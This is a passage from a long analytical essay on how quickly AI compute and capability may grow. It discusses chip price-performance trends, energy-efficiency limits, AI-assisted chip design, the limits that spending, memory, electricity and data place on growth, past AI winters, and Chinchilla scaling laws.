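Chip prices have also risen, but more slowly than performance. Nvidia's best GPU cost $5,700 in 2016. Its 2022 successor, the H100, cost $34,000 but did 17 times as much calculation per dollar. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 chip and has about 200 times the performance. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

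### Chips that did not start as graphics cards

Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for neural networks from the start. According to Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of this advantage comes from the lack of a markup rather than from better design. Epoch AI counts what Google pays the firms that make its chips, while the price of an Nvidia GPU includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Avoiding that margin saves a developer money once, but it does not make chips improve any faster afterwards.

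TPUs also show how growth in total computing power can combine better chips with more chips. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that their total computing power was double that of the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

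Cerebras, a Californian company, has gone furthest from the usual design. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and makes one chip the size of a dinner plate. Its third version, from 2024, has 4 trillion transistors and 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its cores. Data has so little distance to travel that the memory bandwidth, by the company's figures, is 21,000 terabytes a second, about a thousand times Rubin's, which makes the chip very quick at generating text. But its memory holds less than a sixth as much data as Rubin's, so a large model has to be split across several wafers. Cerebras is too small to have much effect on the average cost of computing, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its calculation.

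### How fast computing gets cheaper and more efficient

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Davidson's model assumed that it would double more slowly at first, every three years.

This figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily, because it covers only three years of sales and nearly all the improvement came from one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while customers mostly bought the H100, and then roughly doubled each year once Blackwell took over. The statistical range for the growth rate is 36% to 66%, but even that range does not account for the possibility that the next generation will be a smaller step.

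Longer records point to slower growth. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007. A rate between 30% and 50% a year seems reasonable.

Much of the disagreement among such studies is about what to count. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware grew by 36% a year, with extra gains from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues include Tensor Cores in the main trend and get 62%. They argue that leaving them out understates what buyers gained. They are right about the past, but their figure is a weaker guide to future growth, because the arrival of 16-bit circuits and then Tensor Cores raised speed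 roughly tenfold and Nvidia cannot introduce them again. Their criticism of "Huang's law", a claim of very rapid GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, is stronger. The claim compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent growth rate.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace, probably nearer to 30% a year than 40%. Epoch AI says that leading chips do about 40% more calculation per watt each year, but it also says that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which is closer to 30%. Its example of a Blackwell chip that does three times as much per watt as the A100 did four years earlier works out at 32% a year. For whole AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that efficiency improved 34% a year. Over the same period, the power those supercomputers needed doubled every year, because their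 owners added chips much faster than efficiency improved.

### How long chips would take on their own

If developers never spent more on a training run and never found a better algorithm, effective compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. At 49% a year, the formula from the last section shows that crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would take 4 / 0.173, or about 23 years.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Yearly factor | Years to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
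|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023, high end | 1.66 | 18 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023, best estimate | 1.49 | 23 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit, since 2007 | 1.41 | 27 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023, low end | 1.36 | 30 |
| Epoch AI, since the early 2010s | 1.32 | 33 |

Using shorter numbers would help a little. Moving all training from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would give a developer a one-time gain of at most about a factor of four beyond these rates, equal to three and a half years of growth at 49% a year.

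Training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips gives 5.2, close to the observed growth. The two rates cover different years, so the match is partly luck, but the proportions are clear enough. Measured in orders of magnitude, better chips supply about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending supplies the rest.

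If chips stopped improving while everything else continued, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a 10,000-fold increase would take 7.6 years instead of 5.7. If algorithms also became three times more efficient every year, as in the last section's fast example, the time needed would rise only from 3.4 years to about four. So when money is plentiful, a halt in chip progress would add between a few months and a couple of years.

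That conclusion depends on how fast spending grows. Spending cannot rise 3.5-fold a year for decades, and once it levels off, better chips become the main source of extra computing power. Developers might also have spent less if each dollar had not bought more computing power every year. Grossman's condition therefore matters most in a long transition. A short transition also needs reasonably good chips, but it would be short mainly for other reasons.

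### Cheaper experiments and cheaper use

Besides allowing larger training runs, better chips help developers find better algorithms. Developers test ideas for algorithms by training models, usually small ones, and most ideas fail. If computing costs half as much, the same budget pays for twice as many tests, or for tests on larger models, whose results are more likely to hold at full size. Some of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms is therefore partly due to hardware.

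Better chips make AI cheaper to use, which matters to anyone who, like Todd, defines general AI partly by its cost. If performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, a system that cost ten times as much as a skilled worker would cost the same as the worker in just under six years, even if it became no more intelligent. Cheaper chips also let a model work longer on each problem for the same money.

AI chips may be improving faster than their peak speeds suggest. Software agents spend much of their time rereading long records of what they have done, so they need memory bandwidth and fast links more than raw arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from buying more chips, but the difference between them reflects a shift to hardware better suited to agents. Nvidia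 projects that, on workloads it chose, its Rubin chips will produce text at a tenth of the cost of its Blackwell chips and train a 10-trillion-parameter model with a quarter as many GPUs. The training gain may be smaller for smaller models.

### Whether AI can speed up chip design

If AI could design better chips, and those chips were used to train better AI, hardware progress might accelerate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, call this the chip technology feedback loop. It covers all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, which manufactures chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print the circuits. So far the loop exists mainly in theory, and the best-known practical results come from Google.

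To lay out a chip, designers have to arrange large blocks, such as memory units, so that the wires between them are short and the finished chip is fast. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Google researchers described a system that learned to do this by trial and error. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months. Google later named the system AlphaChip and said it had helped design several generations of TPU.

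Other researchers disputed the comparison. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as closely as it could and reported in 2023 that it often did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google's team replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, as Google did, and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's article and let it stand. Google's objections are fair, but they do not establish that AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools, because outsiders cannot repeat Google's work on its private TPU designs. Google has used the layouts in real TPUs, which is good evidence that the method works. But layout is only one of many steps in developing a chip, so this is weak evidence that the method makes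 chips improve faster.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is more general. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the best ones. Google said AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits to remove from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and that engineers had checked the change and would include it in a future TPU. AlphaEvolve also made one component of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. These savings are useful but small compared with an ordinary year's progress in hardware, and Google was reporting on its own product.

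Even a very good chip design takes years to have much effect. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. Factories then have to make the chip in quantity, and customers have to replace the chips they already own. The H100 came out in 2022, but spending on it and the closely related H200 did not peak until the third quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures.

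With a year of design added to those two years, a chip takes about three years to go from the start of work to its widest sale, as long as Davidson's median estimate for the whole of takeoff. AI could shorten the design stage, but that would not by itself make a factory process silicon faster or add memory production, which was already short in late 2025. In a fast takeoff, the first chips that AI had substantially redesigned would arrive near the end. Software changes don't have to wait for a factory, so AI research assistants would probably shorten the transition through better algorithms well before they did so through better hardware. If the transition lasts another ten or twenty years, AI-designed chips could go through several generations, and the feedback could matter a great deal.

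### The limits on energy per operation

Chips use most of their energy to move electrical charge along wires and switch transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum efficiency of chips built with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all modern chips. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. If efficiency improves by 30% to 40% a year, chips will reach that limit around 2040, though progress may well slow before then as improvements get harder to find.

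The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. But even if the ceiling were ten times higher, chips could become only 2,000 times more efficient than in 2023, still short of 10,000. The limit is on energy efficiency rather than price, so manufacturers could keep making chips cheaper after they stopped making them more efficient.

Other kinds of hardware might go further. Erasing a bit of information always releases at least a small amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures per operation and calculate that chips could in principle become about three million times more efficient before reaching this limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might do better still. Approaching the limit or surpassing it would take a different technology from the one in today's factories, and the calculation doesn't include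 a date for that.

With CMOS at its estimated ceiling, 10,000 times as much calculation would still use about 50 times as much electricity.

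## Money, electricity, memory and data: how long computing power can keep growing

Developers have enlarged their training runs mainly by buying more chips and running them for longer, and neither trend can last. Training runs will probably stop getting longer around 2027, and if spending kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach about 8% of world output by 2030. Computing power will still grow after that, but more slowly, so general AI is probably more likely to arrive in a given year before the slowdown than in a given year after it.

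### More chips, running for longer

Epoch AI's central estimate is that training compute grows fivefold each year, with a range of four to six. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as the largest run by mid-2022. Developers now publish little about their models, so larger runs may exist.

Training compute has grown partly because developers train their models for longer. Training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months. A longer run makes little sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. On the current trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027, though any year from 2025 to 2029 fits the data. If everything else stayed the same,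 training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

The rest came from more and better chips. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than that because it was using just 10% to 15% of the total, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The remainder served smaller developers, image and biology models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

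This slack will not last long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power, and theirs quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

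Growth looks fairly safe for the next two years because much of the hardware exists or is under construction. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If it spent nine months on one training run at 40% of its peak speed, it would do about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 28 times as much as Grok 4 needed. Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could do about 70 times as much as Grok 4 needed. If training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach that size in early 2028, just after Hyperion is due. However, a run that large would need all of Hyperion for nine months.

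### Who pays

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the largest data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital spending, which covers chips, buildings and other long-lasting assets. The figures from 2027 on are averages of financial analysts' forecasts.

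| Year | Capital spending (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 |
| 2022 | 159 |
| 2024 | 241 |
| 2025 | 416 |
| 2026 | 777 |
| 2027 | about 1,100 |
| 2028 | about 1,200 |
| 2029 | about 1,100 |
| 2030 | about 1,200 |

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from company accounts that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. By his count, they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, and he thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion that the company spent that quarter.

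The companies can no longer pay for this out of what they earn. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of five hyperscalers (these four and Oracle) was growing 70% a year and the cash from their operations 23%, so that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. Over the first nine months of the year, the five spent $556.9 billion and their operations brought in $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט*. Spending had not exceeded cash before in figures going back to 2011.

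Investors appear wary of higher capital spending. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. In a November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* contrasts this with its own survey of 180 executives at large American companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budget. However, that survey dates from the summer, and stating a plan to keep buying doesn't commit an executive to doing so.

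Companies can also borrow. Lenders have committed nearly $50 billion to data centres and chips for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was under $9 billion when it announced the programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest deal, in which a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's TPUs and rents them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most lenders with this protection charge 5.75% interest, while those without it charge 8.5%.

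Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. This seems right for the next year or two. But Broadcom and Google, which guarantee the loans, earn their money from the AI boom too, so a collapse in demand would weaken them just when lenders needed them to pay.

Revenue eventually has to cover the cost of computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If everything the four largest spenders bought in 2026 lasted that long, they would have to earn about $120 billion a year to recover that year's spending, before paying for electricity or making a profit. This comparison overstates the AI revenue they need, because buildings last longer than servers and the cloud companies have many other customers. Still, AI revenue has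 to keep multiplying to justify purchases on this scale every year.

The size of the economy is a firmer limit. AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing 70% a year, it would pass 5% of world output around 2029 and 8% in 2030, unless AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Analysts' forecasts level off much earlier, in 2027, but analysts have been too cautious before. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Money will therefore probably become the main limit between 2028 and 2030, or sooner if investors lose patience.

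### When the money ran out before

Funding cuts have already ended two AI booms. In the 1950s and 1960s a few government agencies paid for most of the research, encouraged by researchers' confident predictions. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the grants for it stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that methods which worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. Britain stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities, and the American defence research agency DARPA cut its funding at about the same time.

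This first winter ended around 1980, when companies found a use for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. At Digital Equipment Corporation, one such program worked out which parts each customer's order needed and reportedly saved the firm tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan announced a large national AI project soon afterwards, and the United States and Britain responded with their own.

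Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed in cases their rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, computers specialised for AI programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations had become as fast and cost less. DARPA cut its funding again. The second winter had no clear end. Work on statistical methods continued with modest funding in the 1990s, often under other names, and large investments returned only after 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

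The present boom has far more paying customers than earlier ones, and spending would have to fall much further to end it. If the four largest spenders halved their combined budgets in 2027, to about $370 billion, they would still spend nearly as much as the hyperscalers did in 2025. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, that money would buy about twice as much computing power as in 2025. Chips already installed would also keep working. A crash could lengthen the transition by several years, but it would probably not stop research the way Lighthill's report did in Britain.

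### Memory, packaging and wafers

The supply of chips can limit the growth of computing power even when there is money to buy more. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and advanced packaging, which joins the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) documents how the shortage has moved from one of these to another.

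Chip packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, which does nearly all of it, responded by raising its capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Some shortage remains, but TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast that it would shrink from about 20% of demand to 10% during 2026. So manufacturers can ease even a severe shortage in about two years if customers pay enough.

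Memory became the main constraint in 2025. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and all three have sold nearly everything they can produce. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and equipment. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory now makes up almost two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, so when its price rises, each dollar of capital spending buys less computing power.

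The processors themselves have been easier to get, because AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI. If their use of wafers doubled every year and factories did not expand, they would need the entire supply by about 2028. After that, the production of AI chips could grow only as fast as companies built new factories.

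### Electricity

The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. OpenAI forecasts that its total capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, at least five times what it had at the end of 2025.

The world as a whole can supply this much electricity. The International Energy Agency projected in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024 but just under 3% of the world's electricity. The companies behind Anthropic's TPU lease hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Running 20 gigawatts continuously would use 175 terawatt-hours a year, about a third of the projected increase.

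The difficulty is getting power to a particular site soon enough. A company can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, but the agency found that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. A site that already has a large connection is therefore worth much more than one without, which is partly why Anthropic's buildout uses five sites from several developers. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

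Developers can avoid some of the wait by installing gas turbines next to the data centre, as xAI did in Memphis. This power is expensive, but a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and only about $0.9 billion a year to run. Leaving the chips idle for a year would therefore waste far more money than the turbines cost.

Electricity is already delaying individual projects, but it probably won't do much to slow the growth of total computing power before 2028. Todd estimated in 2025 that AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if chip sales only held steady. Ten times as many chips would need 40% or more, which would require building a huge amount of new generating capacity.

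### Human-written text

Larger models also need more training text. By the usual rule, a developer with five times as much compute needs a little over twice as much text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

This limit may already be close, but developers have found a partial way around it. They give a model many problems with checkable answers, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. The new model can solve harder problems, and those solutions become more training data. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that such data, along with what models learn by acting in simulations and the real world, may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly.

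That is plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Nobody can check a business strategy that quickly, and good records of how people manage a difficult client or a long project are rare. The shortage of text is therefore more likely to make progress more uneven than to stop it everywhere.

### Before 2030 or much later

Todd and others argue that these limits leave two likely outcomes. Either AI becomes good enough to help pay for and carry out its own development while money, chips and researchers are still increasing quickly, or that growth slows between about 2028 and 2032 and the wait for general AI becomes much longer. In 2025 Todd gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, though he said his estimate could vary from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

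If each further tenfold increase in effective compute is equally likely to be enough for general AI, the chance of success in a given year depends on the factor by which developers increase effective compute that year. The table uses Davidson's 10,000-fold gap to show what happens as growth slows.

| Situation | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years to cross the gap |
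|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs keep growing at the recent rate | 5 times | 3 times | 3.4 |
| Developers grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 times | 3 times | 4.6 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5 times | 3 times | 6.1 |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms slow down | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 11.4 |

At the recent rate, developers cover 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. In the last row they cover 0.35, so the chance of reaching general AI in any one year falls by about 70%. The total chance after 2030 could still be large because it accumulates over many years.

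The argument is weaker if algorithms keep improving when compute growth slows. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that cheaper chips and better algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Todd expects slower growth in compute to slow algorithmic progress too. He also points out that the research workforce can't keep multiplying. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and a company can repeat that only a few times before it runs out of people to hire.

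Recent history gives some support to the idea that AI progress need not track training compute. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. METR has also found that faster growth in compute did not cause the recent acceleration. This is only mildly reassuring, because reasoning models use a great deal of compute to answer questions, which also costs money.

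Any slowdown would also be gradual. If the world's stock of AI compute had just tripled in a year, and companies then held their spending flat while each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, the stock would still double in the first year, then grow by 75% in the second and 64% in the third, as long as the old chips kept running. The last two rows of the table are therefore somewhat too pessimistic about the first few years. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

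Todd allows for outcomes between his two extremes, and these deserve more weight than even odds on the extremes suggest. His central point holds up better than his dates. In 2025 he wrote that an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars was more than the largest technology companies earned in a year, but they spent that much in 2026. Because they did so sooner than he expected, they have less room to increase spending, and the slowdown could begin before 2030.

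## Does intelligence arise from complexity? The evidence from larger models

Grossman's second condition for a short transition was that intelligence arises from complexity. Models built since 2020 support part of this idea. Larger networks trained on more text gain abilities, and researchers can forecast some of the improvement with a formula. But size alone is a poor guide to what a network can do, and nobody has found a size at which a network becomes generally intelligent.

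"Complexity" can stand for at least three different claims:

- Size: a network becomes generally intelligent once it has enough parameters.
- Scale: it needs enough parameters, training data and compute together.
- Complex data: intelligence comes from learning to predict complex patterns, whatever produced them.

Grossman wrote mostly about size. In VentureBeat he took GPT-3 as a sign that intelligence arises "based on the number of synapses", likening parameters to synapses. He also wrote that more data and computing power could lead to astonishing results, which is closer to the claim about scale. GPT-3's abilities could support either claim, because both its size and its training data grew. OpenAI gave it far more parameters than GPT-2 and trained it on 570 gigabytes of text instead of 40, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language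 Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3. Researchers at the workshop found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data.

### A cubic centimetre of brain

Grossman quoted Hinton as saying that a cubic centimetre of brain contains a trillion synapses, and that general AI would probably require a trillion too. GPT-3 was already within a factor of six of that number, and networks with a trillion parameters were reportedly coming. Grossman concluded that AI might match the human brain in size, and perhaps in intelligence, sooner than people expected.

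A human brain, however, fills roughly 1,200 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. If all of it were as dense as Hinton's cubic centimetre, it would have more than 1,000 trillion synapses. Much of the brain is long-distance wiring with few synapses, so the usual estimates are lower, from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By this measure GPT-3 was between 600 and 6,000 times smaller than a brain, and a network with a trillion parameters would still be at least a hundred times smaller.

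Hinton's remark was also a guess about what general AI would require, and Grossman turned it into a guess about what would be enough to produce it. Parameters and synapses are not very alike either, since synapses keep changing as an animal learns, unlike a trained model's parameters.

Animal brains are further evidence against the claim about size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and 257 billion in an African elephant's. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a person's. But another group estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons. More neurons probably do help among closely related animals with similar brains (a chimpanzee has roughly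 a third as many as a person), but they don't make up for a different brain design or way of life.

### The trillion-parameter models

The networks that Grossman had heard about appeared in 2021. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists Google's Switch Transformer at 1.7 trillion parameters and its GLaM at 1.2 trillion. Neither was close to general AI, and the AI100 study that year still classed every leading application as narrow. Both were "mixtures of experts", networks divided into parts, only a few of which process any given token. Because most of its parameters are unused for each token, such a network takes much less computation to train than one of the same size that uses them all.

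Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then showed that even ordinary networks had become too big for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. Using about the same amount of compute, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of that size, on more than four times as much text. In the table, training compute is six operations per parameter per token, a standard approximation. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25%, and human experts average about 90%.

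| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat GPT-3 by 24 points with 40% as many parameters. It also did better on most tests than Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. The comparison with GPT-3 is a little unfair, because Chinchilla used almost twice as much compute and newer training methods. Gopher is the better comparison, because DeepMind made only a few small changes to the training method between Gopher and Chinchilla, and the models differed mainly in that Chinchilla had fewer parameters and more training text.

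A trillion parameters was therefore the wrong target in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would make the best use of its compute only when trained on about 21 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 70 times the text and 400 times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. By the same rule, a network with 100 trillion parameters, the low estimate for a brain, would need roughly 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly seven times Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all usable public text.

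Size does matter when the data stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens each. The larger models could do arithmetic that the smaller ones could not. But they also used more compute, so size was not the only difference.

### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

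A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and compute. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. On each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.3. Researchers average this over a large amount of text.

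Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

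For GPT-3, N is 175 billion and N^0.34 is about 6,650, so the second term is 406.4 / 6,650, or 0.06. D is 300 billion and D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the third term is 410.7 / 1,635, or 0.25. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. The same calculation for Chinchilla gives 1.94.

| Model and fit | Unavoidable loss | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
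| GPT-3, published fit | 1.69 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, published fit | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| GPT-3, corrected fit | 1.82 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures. The fit is to DeepMind's text, so for GPT-3 it predicts how a model of that size would have done on DeepMind's data.)

The formula weakens the claim about size. Even an infinitely large network trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of about 1.94 or 1.95, because infinite size removes only the second term. That is no better than Chinchilla's loss by the published fit and only slightly better by the corrected fit, though Chinchilla has just 70 billion parameters.

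The corrected fit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by Epoch AI. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts, fitted the formula again and got different values. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too much, and the program searching for the best values had stopped too early, which one of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed. DeepMind also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when it had done only about 400.

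The error did little harm to the practical advice. DeepMind's two other methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, and so does the corrected formula, whereas the uncorrected one gave about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio hardly changes as models grow because the exponents a and b are nearly equal, so size and text should grow at about the same rate. The correction does lower the estimate of how much room for improvement is left, since it puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.16 above the unavoidable level, compared with 0.25 in the published fit.

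Later work has made researchers more careful about such fits but has not overturned the general pattern. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula whose prediction errors are mostly lower than Chinchilla's. Developers also deliberately depart from 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and that a company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer because it costs less to run.

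### Why lower loss is not the same as intelligence

The differences in loss look small compared with the differences in ability. By the published fit, a model of GPT-3's size gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5%, as a geometric average, and Chinchilla gives it 14.4%. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 18%. Most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict, and we learn little from improvement on them. A model that gets slightly better at predicting the few tokens that complete a proof may be far more useful, but its average loss will barely change.

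The size of a drop in loss doesn't reliably predict the size of the gain in test scores. The published formula predicts that Gopher's loss should be only 0.01 lower than GPT-3's, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher on MMLU. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the predicted drop is nearly 0.06, about six times as large, but the score rose by less than 8 points. This is partly because DeepMind used different text from OpenAI, and the formula counts tokens without regard to their quality.

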